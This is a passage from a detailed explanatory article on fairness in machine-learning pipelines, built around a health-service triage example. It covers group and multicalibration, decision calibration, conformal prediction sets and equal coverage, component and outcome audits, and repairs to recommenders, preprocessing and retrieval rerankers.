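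### Separate probabilities for each group

In this example, calibrating the score separately for men and women solves the problem. The 80% becomes 40% for men and 90% for women, the 20% becomes 10% and 60%, and the doctors make the right choice in all four rows.

It helps the health service much less. Flagged people have about an 89% chance of need in both groups, while unflagged people have a 4% chance in group A and 22% in group B, or 13% if the service pools the groups. Here is what the planner can do with 575 visits, which is one for every flag, and with 800:

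| Visits | Chance of need for unflagged people | Need met, A | Need met, B | People in need visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575 | Pooled or separate | 90% | 60% | 510 |
| 800 | 13% for everyone | 92% | 66% | 540 |
| 800 | 4% in A, 22% in B | 90% | 72% | 559 |

With 575 visits, the separate probabilities change nothing, because flagged people still come first. With 800, a planner that has only the pooled figure has no reason to prefer one unflagged person to another, so it spreads the extra 225 visits at random. A planner with the separate figures sends all 225 to group B, which reaches 19 more people in need and narrows the gap from 25 percentage points to 18.

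Even so, about 176 of those 225 visits go to people who don't need one, because calibration makes the stated uncertainty accurate but doesn't supply the information the model lacks. When visits are scarce, calibration can also create a new gap between groups, as it did for the planner that sent all 200 visits to group B.

A calibrated score can also be much less informative than this one. Suppose the model ignored group B's messages and assigned everyone in the group a 40% chance of need. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated within the group. With 575 visits, the planner would first visit the 305 flagged people in group A and then 270 people in group B at random, of whom 108 would be in need. The visits would reach 90% of those in need in group A and 27% in group B.

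*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how a lender could discriminate while staying calibrated. The lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan, and so refuse the members who would have repaid. This needn't be deliberate, because an algorithm that maximizes the lender's profit may learn to tell people apart mainly in groups where more of them repay.

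### The conflict with equal error rates

The classifier in the worked example has very unequal true positive rates, 90% and 60%, but a flag means almost the same thing in both groups. Equal error rates would change that. If the classifier flagged 90% of people in need and 5% of everyone else in both groups, 89% of the flagged people in group A would be in need and 92% of those in group B. The cause is the different level of need, p, in the formula

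share of flagged people in need = true positive rate × p / (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

The service could attach a separate probability to the flag in each group, but the conflict would then reappear in the scores, because people in need would average 80% in group A and 84% in group B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite three earlier proofs that a calibrated score cannot give the groups equal averages both among people in need and among people not in need, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal levels of need.

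Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with a deliberately artificial example. A forecaster predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days a year ahead, giving every day an 80% chance of rain in the first city and 20% in the second. It then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could hope. But the mayor of the first city complains that her sunny days had a forecast of 80% rain, while equally sunny days in the other city had 20%. Nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not consider the unequal errors in themselves a sign of discrimination.

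The defence is convincing when the uncertainty lies in the cases themselves, but weaker when it comes from the model. A nurse who understands group B's dialect could tell many of the 160 missed people from the others today, so their low scores partly reflect the model's failure to use available information. Checking calibration doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equal error rates are the better goal in some settings, for instance to make up for past discrimination.

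### Multicalibration

The example of the men and women could be repeated inside any group. A score calibrated for women may be wrong for older women, or for women in one district. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration for a large collection of subgroups at once, and the subgroups may overlap. A score is α-multicalibrated if, for each subgroup in the collection and each score v, the average true probability among the members with that score is within α of v. (The full definition leaves out a small fraction of people whose scores are too rare to check.)

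The collection could contain every subgroup defined by four yes-or-no facts, such as "over 70, lives alone, wrote at night, no earlier visit", so nobody has to decide in advance which of them deserve protection. With 20 such facts on file, there are 77,520 of these subgroups.

The basic method is a loop:

1. Start with any score.
2. Look for a subgroup, and a score within it, where the average outcome differs from the score by more than the tolerance.
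3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such subgroup is left.

Each correction brings the scores closer to the truth on average, so the loop must end. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of models, there is a multicalibrated score with an average squared error less than 6α above that of the best model in the set.

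A user can then take the score at face value within every subgroup in the collection. In each subgroup, following the score is no worse than treating everybody or nobody, up to the tolerance. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) also describes a 2022 result that connects multicalibration with "omniprediction". An omnipredictor is a single predictor for many users who weigh false alarms and misses differently, and it serves each user as well as the best model for that user in a benchmark class.

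The price is data. The number of labelled cases that is enough for the method grows in proportion to

log(number of subgroups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Adding subgroups is cheap, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithm. Precision is expensive. Halving the tolerance α multiplies the requirement by 45, and halving the size of the smallest subgroup multiplies it by almost 3. This is an upper limit, and real problems may need less. But in the worked example, if each of the 20 facts independently split people in half, a subgroup defined by four of them would hold only 125 of the 2,000 people, and the service would have to divide those again by score.

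The general method also needs more computing time as the number of subgroups grows, because it checks them one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the computing time must in general grow as some power of the number of subgroups, whatever the method. Faster methods are possible only when the collection of subgroups has a structure that a learning algorithm can exploit.

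*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction. Multicalibration therefore uses more data than necessary when the goal is only to serve many decision-makers well, without a guarantee for each subgroup.

Researchers disagree about whether multicalibration is worth the trouble in practice. The usual procedure trains a model on part of the data and uses the rest to correct it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier benchmark results in which this did worse, even on multicalibration itself, than training on all the data and using an ordinary calibration method. By contrast, *MCGrad* (2025) reports that a multicalibration method in commercial use improved both multicalibration and performance measures that tend to track business results, while ordinary calibration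 did not. Data size may explain the disagreement, because a company with web-scale data can set some aside without noticeably hurting its model.

*MCGrad* also reports that industry has hardly adopted multicalibration. Many engineers struggled to say which groups their models should protect and had no guidelines for deciding, so the paper's method does not require them to specify the groups.

Multicalibration can't go beyond what is in the data. If the health service knows only a person's group and whether the classifier flagged them, the separate probabilities in the table above are already multicalibrated for every subgroup the service can identify, and the gap between 90% and 60% remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also don't address unfair data. If the experts who label group B's messages overlook people in need, a multicalibrated score will reproduce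 their mistakes in every subgroup.

### Decision calibration

Another way to strengthen calibration is to start from the decisions people will make with a score. This approach matters most when a model chooses among many answers. For example, a skin-lesion classifier that distinguishes seven conditions outputs a list of seven probabilities. Full calibration would require that, among patients with the same list, the conditions occur in exactly the listed proportions. Even with every probability rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists, and few would come up often enough to check.

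A hospital doesn't need all that if it only has to choose between a few actions, such as treating a patient, calling them back or doing nothing. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim et al., 2021) defines a model as decision calibrated for a set of users if each of them can correctly work out, from the predictions alone, the average loss from their own decision rule or from that of another user with the same number of actions. A loss is how bad a user rates a combination of action and outcome, such as leaving a cancer untreated.

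This gives the user two guarantees. Choosing the action that looks best according to the predictions is at least as good, on average, as following any of the other rules covered. The user also knows the average loss in advance, so a hospital that rarely learns what happened to its patients can still plan for the number of cancers it will miss.

The data requirement is much smaller than for full calibration because a user with three actions sorts patients into only three sets. Within each set, the average predicted probability of each condition must match how often that condition occurs. This must hold for every sorting that some user's losses could produce, but Zhao and colleagues show that the number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and conditions. For full calibration, it can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

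They tested their method on skin-lesion images, using a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. Before the correction, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would generally have suffered a much larger loss than the predictions implied. Afterwards, the actual and predicted losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, the actual losses fell only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. So the hospital mostly gained a better estimate of its losses. On everyday images in 1,000 categories, the method helped less and was more prone to overfitting.

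These guarantees are averages over the whole population, and they cover only decision rules that depend on the prediction alone. The model of the 50 men and 50 women meets the standard perfectly, however a doctor weighs the possible outcomes. The standard doesn't cover decisions that also take the patient's sex into account, and Zhao and colleagues point to multicalibration for such cases.

For an individual, the choice between two equally good models may matter more than the calibration of either. Suppose 400 people fall into four equal sets according to whether their message sounds urgent and whether they were recently in hospital:

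| | Recently in hospital | Not recently in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds urgent | 90% in need | 50% in need |
| Doesn't sound urgent | 50% in need | 10% in need |

A model that uses only the wording gives 70% to the top row and 30% to the bottom row. A model that uses only the hospital records gives 70% to the left column and 30% to the right. Both are calibrated and equally accurate, but with a cut-off of 50% they disagree about 200 of the 400 people.

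Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, point out that decision calibration allows this kind of disagreement, and show that forcing two models to agree can make decisions worse. In one of their examples, an earlier reconciliation method makes the models' predictions for eight patients agree, but changes the recommendation for one healthy patient from no treatment to treatment. Their own method corrects the predictions and the resulting decisions together, and it led to lower losses than the earlier method in their experiments.

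### Prediction sets and equal coverage

A component can also express uncertainty by passing on a list of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds such a list, called a prediction set, so that it contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. This frequency is the coverage. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Take a sample of cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
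2. For each case, calculate how badly the right answer fits according to the model, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these values stay below.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose value is below the threshold.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, as long as new cases resemble the sample. A bad model produces long lists. But the 90% is an average, and coverage can be lower for a group whose cases are harder to predict. Since 2020, many researchers have therefore treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness, which is easy to achieve by setting a separate threshold for each group.

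In the worked example there are only two possible answers, and the target is 90% coverage. The classifier's single answer is right for 93.5% of group A, so nobody in that group needs a longer list. It is right for only 81% of group B. To reach 90% there, the service would have to replace "not in need" with "could be either" for about 411 of the 730 unflagged people. Both groups would then have at least 90% coverage, but 41% of group B would have a list that includes both answers and so rules nothing out.

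### The trials with people

Fairness depends on what happens when people act on these sets. An earlier trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), found that conformal sets raise people's accuracy on average. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether every group benefited equally.

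The study had 600 participants, recruited online, with 200 for each of three tasks. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In another, they read a short biography and chose the occupation from 10 options. In the third, they heard an actor's voice and chose the emotion from 8 options. The groups were based on the people being judged, not the participants. The photograph task had four age categories, and the other two tasks compared women and men.

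The study randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. One quarter had no help. The others saw prediction sets built from the same model with a target of 90% overall coverage. Depending on the condition, the sets used a single threshold, separate thresholds to equalize coverage, or a non-conformal method that fixes the average set length. After 20 practice rounds, each participant answered 50 questions, for a total of 30,000 responses.

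The researchers compared each group's odds of a correct answer with and without help, allowing for how difficult each item was. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people are right 60% of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.37 raises this to about 67%, and one of 0.91 lowers it to about 58%. The last column below divides the odds ratio of the group that benefited most by that of the group that benefited least, so 1 means an equal benefit:

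| Task | Type of set | Gap in coverage | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Single threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Fixed average size | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Single threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
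| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Single threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Equal coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Voices | Fixed average size | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, equal coverage made the benefits less equal than a single threshold did. Cresswell and colleagues had proposed an explanation beforehand, which also applies to group B's messages. To raise coverage for a group that is harder for the model, the method has to add answers to that group's sets, and a longer set is less helpful to the person choosing from it. With the photographs, equal coverage gave an odds ratio of 1.37 for young people but 0.91 for old people, so the sets may have made participants worse at judging old people than they were on their own.

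That last figure is not statistically significant. Old people appeared in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each condition produced roughly 160 answers about them. The odds ratios for people of unknown age weren't significant either, nor was the one for male voices under equal coverage. The ratio of benefits is only descriptive. It always compares the best-served group with the worst-served, so chance alone pushes it above 1, especially with four groups. The argument depends mainly on the three tasks agreeing, but all three would point this way about one time in eight even if equal coverage made no difference.

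Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes, because the benefits tended to be more equal when the sets were of similar length. In the biographies, however, similar lengths did not lead to similar benefits. With a fixed average size, the sets for women and men differed in length by only 0.01 answers, but the odds ratios were 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men, as unequal as under equal coverage.

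### Later tests of the finding

The main follow-up comes partly from the same researchers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, replaced the participants with language models, which made it cheap to test five kinds of conformal set and a fourth task, predicting people's income bracket. They first checked whether the models reproduced the human results:

| Ratio of benefits | People, single threshold | People, equal coverage | Language model, single threshold | Language model, equal coverage |
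|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

Equal coverage came out worse every time, but the size of the effect differed widely between the language model and people. The language model showed almost no difference for the biographies and a far larger difference than people did for the voices. Liu and colleagues therefore present the method as a cheap first check before a study with people.

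Across the five methods for building the sets, benefits were less equal in all four tasks when the gap in coverage was smaller, and more equal when the gap in set size was smaller. Each trend has only five data points, one per method. The researchers favour a method that gave a good balance between fairness and usefulness. It sets thresholds by type of answer, putting answers of similar difficulty together and ignoring which group a person belongs to. Another method, which directly limits the length of the sets, had the most equal benefits for photographs and biographies but improved accuracy less. A third independent trial with human participants would settle more than further simulations.

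Equal coverage has the same weakness as ordinary calibration in the example of the 50 men and 50 women, because it holds only for the groups somebody chose. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built sets for a large collection of biographies, with equal coverage for women and men. Within single occupations, coverage still differed between women and men by up to 16 percentage points. Average set size can mislead in the same way. A group may have smaller sets overall only because more of its members work in easily recognized occupations, even if its sets are larger than the other group's within a given occupation.

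Separate thresholds for every combination of gender and occupation would leave too few cases to set each one. Gao and colleagues instead shift the scores slightly within occupations and then set one threshold for each gender as before. This cut the largest gap from 16.1 points to 9.0, and the sets grew by only about 0.01 answers on average. In two tasks with census data, the largest gap also shrank, from 3.7 points to 1.4 and from 3.3 to 2.4. In a fourth task, the gap was already small and grew slightly, from 1.0 to 1.3.

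They also prove a limit that applies to any method of this kind. If overall coverage for women has to stay the same, better coverage for female surgeons means worse coverage for women in other occupations. Suppose 10% of the women are surgeons, half work in occupations where women have better coverage than men, and no better-covered group may lose more than 1 point. Lowering coverage by 1 point for that half allows a 5-point increase for the female surgeons. Coverage for male surgeons can also fall by 1 point, so the gap among surgeons can shrink by at most 6 points.

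## Where in a pipeline should gaps be measured and repaired?

A service that wants to close a gap has to find out which component to change. It can run three kinds of test:

- A component audit compares each component's error rates between groups.
- An outcome audit compares the final decisions.
- A replacement audit puts correct answers in place of one component's output and measures how much of the final gap disappears. This is the test with correct input from the speech and parsing experiments, run separately for each group.

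Take the planner that favours addresses near the clinic, which visits 80% of the flagged people in need in group A and 60% in group B. A component audit finds a gap of 30 percentage points in the classifier and 20 in the planner, and an outcome audit finds one of 36. For the replacement audit, assume that there are enough visits and that a correct planner visits everyone with a flag:

| | In need and visited, A | In need and visited, B | Gap |
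|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline as it is | 72% | 36% | 36 points |
| Correct flags, same planner | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Same flags, correct planner | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Both correct | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If the service replaces the classifier's flags first, the classifier accounts for 16 of the 36 points and the planner for 20. If it replaces the planner first, the classifier accounts for 30 and the planner for 6. The order matters because the pass rates multiply, so correct flags help group B less while the planner still skips many of the people flagged there. Neither order is the right one, but a service that can repair only one component should compare the effects of replacing each one alone, which are 16 points for the classifier and 6 for the planner.

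Counting how many people drop out at each stage also depends on an order. Of every 100 people in need, the classifier loses 10 in group A and 40 in group B, and the planner loses another 18 in A and 24 in B. This attributes 30 points of the gap to the classifier and 6 to the planner, the same as when the service replaces the planner first.

### What each test can miss

Fair components can form an unfair whole, so someone who checks them one by one may find nothing wrong. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give the example of a website that ranks four books by multiplying two predictions:

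| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating after a click | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either prediction alone puts one non-white author first and the other last, with the white authors in between. Ranking by the product of the two predictions puts both white authors on top, because their two middling scores have a larger product than the non-white authors' one high and one low score.

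An outcome audit would catch this, but it can miss gaps that cancel each other out. The planner that favours outlying villages visits 54% of the people in need in each group, so the outcomes look fair. A replacement audit shows that, with correct flags, the same planner would visit 60% of the people in need in group A and 90% in group B, so removing the classifier's errors would create a 30-point gap.

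Averages can hide differences too. Dwork and colleagues describe two equally qualified people who are equally likely to get a job offer and, on average, equally likely to be promoted. Any offer the first person gets carries a 70% chance of promotion, while the second person's offer either guarantees promotion or rules it out. They also object that testing a pipeline only as a whole doesn't show which component to change, and that it ties an employer to the exact combination it tested, although firms often need to change how they pay people.

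A replacement audit needs trusted answers for every group and a way to insert them between components. It also shows only how later components respond to perfect input, which no real repair will produce.

### Simulated repairs in recommenders

Wang and colleagues developed a version of the replacement audit that needs no correct answers. They simulated a fair component by giving each item in one group the score of the item with the same rank in the other group, and then recomputed the final ranking.

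The first test used artificial data in which group A scored higher than group B on both of two components. Group A got 76% of the exposure, a measure of how prominently a group's items appear, and group B got 24%, a gap of 53 points. Repairing component 1 alone left a gap of 49 points, and repairing component 2 alone left 37. Repairing both put group B ahead by 4 points. Component 1 therefore accounts for 4 points of the change if it is repaired first and 41 if it is repaired second.

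On a large commercial recommender, the order of repairs hardly mattered. The recommender's three components predict clicks and two signs of user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked a clicked item above an unclicked item from the other group 58.6% of the time when the clicked item came from group A and 74.1% when it came from group B. Simulated repairs to the three components shifted this gap by 6.6, 7.8 and 3.0 points when made separately, a sum of 17.4, and by 17.8 points when made together. The combined repair raised group A's figure to 67.8% but lowered group B's to 65.5%, so part of the improvement came from ranking group B's clicked items less accurately.

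The researchers then retrained the real models with a penalty for unequal scores. Retraining one component this way left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points, while retraining all three left a gap of 1.3 points. Repairing components separately can therefore work well in practice, although no theorem guarantees it.

### When a better component makes the system worse

Suppose the health service improves its classifier until it flags 90% of the people in need in both groups, but keeps the planner that favours outlying villages. The share of people in need who get a visit stays at 54% in group A and rises from 54% to 81% in group B. This opens a 27-point gap, because the planner's preference had been offsetting the classifier's old errors. If the number of visits is fixed, group A will lose some of its visits.

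Retraining the planner could solve this problem, but retraining isn't always enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call an improvement self-defeating if it makes a later model worse even after engineers have retrained that model. They demonstrated this with street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. One model estimates depth by matching the images from two cameras, and detectors then use its estimates to locate cars and pedestrians. Training the depth model in a different way reduced its average matching error from 1.28 to 1.21. Here is what happened to one type of detector, scored from 0 to 100:

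| Detector | With the old depth model | With the better depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, trained only on those within 20 metres | 30.5 | 34.2 |

The new depth model was more accurate up to 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues think the detector became worse at recognizing nearby pedestrians because it had also learned from distant ones, whose shapes were now noisier. Leaving the distant pedestrians out of its training brought the score back to 34.2, slightly below the original 34.4. With a second type of detector, the same two changes together raised the score from 43.0 to 46.1.

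An improvement can also fail because it makes two components more alike. If an engineer replaces a weak classifier with a copy of a stronger one that the pipeline already uses, the later model loses any independent information the weak classifier provided.

Wu and colleagues left open whether making one model fairer can make a later one less fair. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. In their second artificial dataset, group B's items that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other. The researchers rescaled each group's scores to the same average and spread. Rescaling component 2 alone reduced the gap in exposure from 54 points to 15, but rescaling component 1 as well raised it back up to 39. The likely cause is that the pipeline multiplies the two scores, which are centred on zero after rescaling. An item with one positive and one negative score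 therefore gets a negative product, and group B had many such items.

### Data preparation

Some steps that affect groups differently hardly look like decisions. Before training a classifier, programmers drop incomplete records, rescale numbers and discard columns that seem uninformative. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined 69 such steps in 37 existing pipelines for five public datasets. They removed or replaced one step at a time, retrained the classifier and compared its predictions for each group.

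The effect of a step depended on what followed it. On records of 1,000 German borrowers, putting all numbers on the same scale favoured one sex in a pipeline with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other sex in a pipeline that classified people by their most similar past cases. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier, because the random forest's pipeline contained two other steps. Rescaling alone should barely affect a random forest, since its trees depend only on whether a number is above or below a cut-off.

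Dropping incomplete records was more consistently harmful. About 20% of Titanic passenger records lack at least one value. Two pipelines that dropped these records became biased by sex, while two that replaced the missing values with typical ones did better. Biswas and Rajan cite research showing that missing values are often more common in minority groups, so dropping incomplete records can leave a classifier with few examples from those groups.

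Another German credit pipeline shows how steps can offset each other. Without two of its preparation steps, the classifier gave women a good credit rating 11.7 percentage points less often than men; with both, it gave women a good rating 0.5 points more often. Biswas and Rajan attribute the change to the step that keeps only the six highest-scoring columns, which turned good ratings into bad ones for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. That difference is only 2.5 points, so most of the 12-point change remains unexplained. They suggest choosing later steps to offset the bias of earlier ones, but this would leave the earlier steps biased.

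### Several remedies at once

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine remedies and 50 combinations of them on four public datasets. Some remedies alter the training data, some constrain the classifier's training, and some change its predictions afterwards.

On average, two remedies reduced the gap in favourable outcomes from 12 points to 5, and a third added little. Three remedies beat two on only half of the fairness comparisons, and had lower accuracy or a lower F-measure 75% of the time. Going from no remedy to three lowered the F-measure from 69% to 61% for the better-off groups and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged ones. The gap in F-measure therefore doubled from 6 points to 12.

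A gap can also narrow because the better-off group does worse. In one task, a model predicted from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. Thirteen remedies or combinations of remedies narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed. Only three reduced that share for both sexes, while the other ten raised it for at least one, including five that lowered it for women but raised it for men.

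Ghai and colleagues point out that a lower accuracy score may not be a real loss if past discrimination distorted the labels. But if the labels are correct, as they are in the worked example, which uses true need, more misses leave more people without help.

The remedies also interacted strongly. Across all measures, the combination that appeared most often among the ten best had the same first two remedies as the one that appeared most often among the ten worst. The two combinations differed only in how they adjusted the final predictions.

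### Changing only the reranker

A chatbot that searches documents often has a reranker, which narrows the retriever's pool of documents to the few that the language model will read. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2026) reduces bias by changing only the reranker.

The paper chooses the reranker by ruling out the other components. Changing the document collection means rebuilding it, and the language model is expensive to retrain and usually serves many other purposes. Training the retriever to be fairer may make it miss useful documents, which no later stage can recover. The retriever also encodes each document before the question is known, so it has little information about which group the document would favour in the answer. The reranker processes the question and the document together, and it reorders the pool without changing which documents are in it.

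The researchers asked a chatbot questions that had both a man and a woman as correct answers, so the right reply was "both". The gap is the share of replies naming only the man minus the share naming only the woman. The chatbot favoured men by 2.1 points on questions about actors and filmmakers, and women by 3.6 points on human rights. An outcome audit that pooled the topics would have understated the problem, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the paper's main illustration, which uses only five of the nine topics, the gaps have an average size of 1.75 points but cancel to −0.04. Across all nine, the average size is 1.69 points and the gaps cancel less completely, to −0.64.

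Checking the search results would not have revealed the direction of the chatbot's bias either. On eight of the nine topics, the woman's article was more likely than the man's to be among the five documents the language model read, but the chatbot favoured the man on four of those eight.

The researchers therefore trained a separate version of the reranker for each topic, using the language model's own answers. They showed the language model one document at a time and recorded whom it named. They then trained the reranker to prefer documents that led to the group the chatbot had been neglecting on that topic:

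| | Average size of the gap | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.69 points | 55.1% |
| Equal numbers of documents about men and women | 1.93 points | 55.4% |
| One retrained reranker for all topics | 1.75 points | 55.5% |
| A retrained retriever for each topic | 1.18 points | 54.8% |
| A retrained reranker for each topic | 0.83 points | 55.2% |

The separate rerankers halved the gap without lowering accuracy. On a second dataset, whose questions were not used in training, they reduced it by 40%, from 1.56 points to 0.94. With a different reranker or language model, the gap shrank by 31% to 33%.

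This doesn't prove that the reranker is a better target than the retriever, because the two methods also learned from different information. The researchers trained the retriever on the gender of the person each document was about, not on the language model's answers.

Medicine was the only topic in the table's data where the gap grew, from 0.46 to 0.58 points. The retrieved documents seldom led the language model to name either person, so the reranker had few useful alternatives among the 30 in its pool.

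### Early or late repair

*Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* argues for repairing the first stage. If a shopping site's first stage drops most of the relevant products from small businesses, the second stage has too few left to produce a fair list. Many second-stage methods also divide attention among groups according to each group's share of the remaining items, so they use the unequal selection as their standard for fairness.

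The paper's remedy is to keep adding each group's highest-scoring items until a cautious estimate of the number of relevant ones reaches a target. If the model scores a group's items inaccurately, that group gets a longer list, which slows the second stage. The company that runs the model then bears the burden of its errors, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group.

The argument for repairing gaps late is that only the final decision shows who is harmed. Later steps can undo an early repair, as when a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women led to a group of finalists that was 41% women. In the reranker study, the search results were also a poor guide to the chatbot's answers.

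Which stage loses more can depend on how the system is set up. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) splits a recommender's shortfall into two parts: one arises because the best item is not among the candidates, and the other because the ranker doesn't pick the best candidate. In tests with Amazon reviews, missing candidates caused most of the shortfall when few components proposed items, and the ranker caused most of it when many did. Hron and colleagues measured overall performance, but the same split for each group would show how much repairing the ranker could achieve.

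In the worked example with the planner that favours addresses near the clinic, a perfect planner could raise group B's share of visits from 36% to at most 60%. Having a nurse reread the unflagged messages could raise group B's true positive rate to 90%, but the planner would reduce that to 54% in the final visits, compared with 72% in group A. The service therefore needs both repairs. It should measure the gap in the final visits, repair each stage where people drop out, and then measure again. If the flags are only used to count need, nobody drops out, and it is enough to correct the count afterwards using each group's error rates.

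### When different organisations own the parts

Suppose one company sells the classifier and the health service runs the planner. To make an early repair, the company needs test messages from the groups the service treats and needs to know what the planner does with a flag. Wu and colleagues note that one model may feed hundreds or thousands of others, so a change that suits one customer may harm another. The service can make its own early repair by rereading unflagged messages, but only if the company's product lets it see them.

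For a late repair, the service needs each person's group, permission to use it, reliable information on who was in need, and notice of every update to the classifier. A replacement audit requires a product that accepts corrected flags between the two components. If the product is closed, the service can still compare the flags and the final visits with true need, but it can't test how better flags would change the planner's output.

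The organisations don't have to reveal their whole systems to each other. The first-stage designs that Dwork and colleagues propose require only an agreed limit on the later rules. Someone still has to pass that limit on and make sure the later stage keeps to it. Dwork and colleagues mention that a manager who sets pay may not even know that software screened the applicants.
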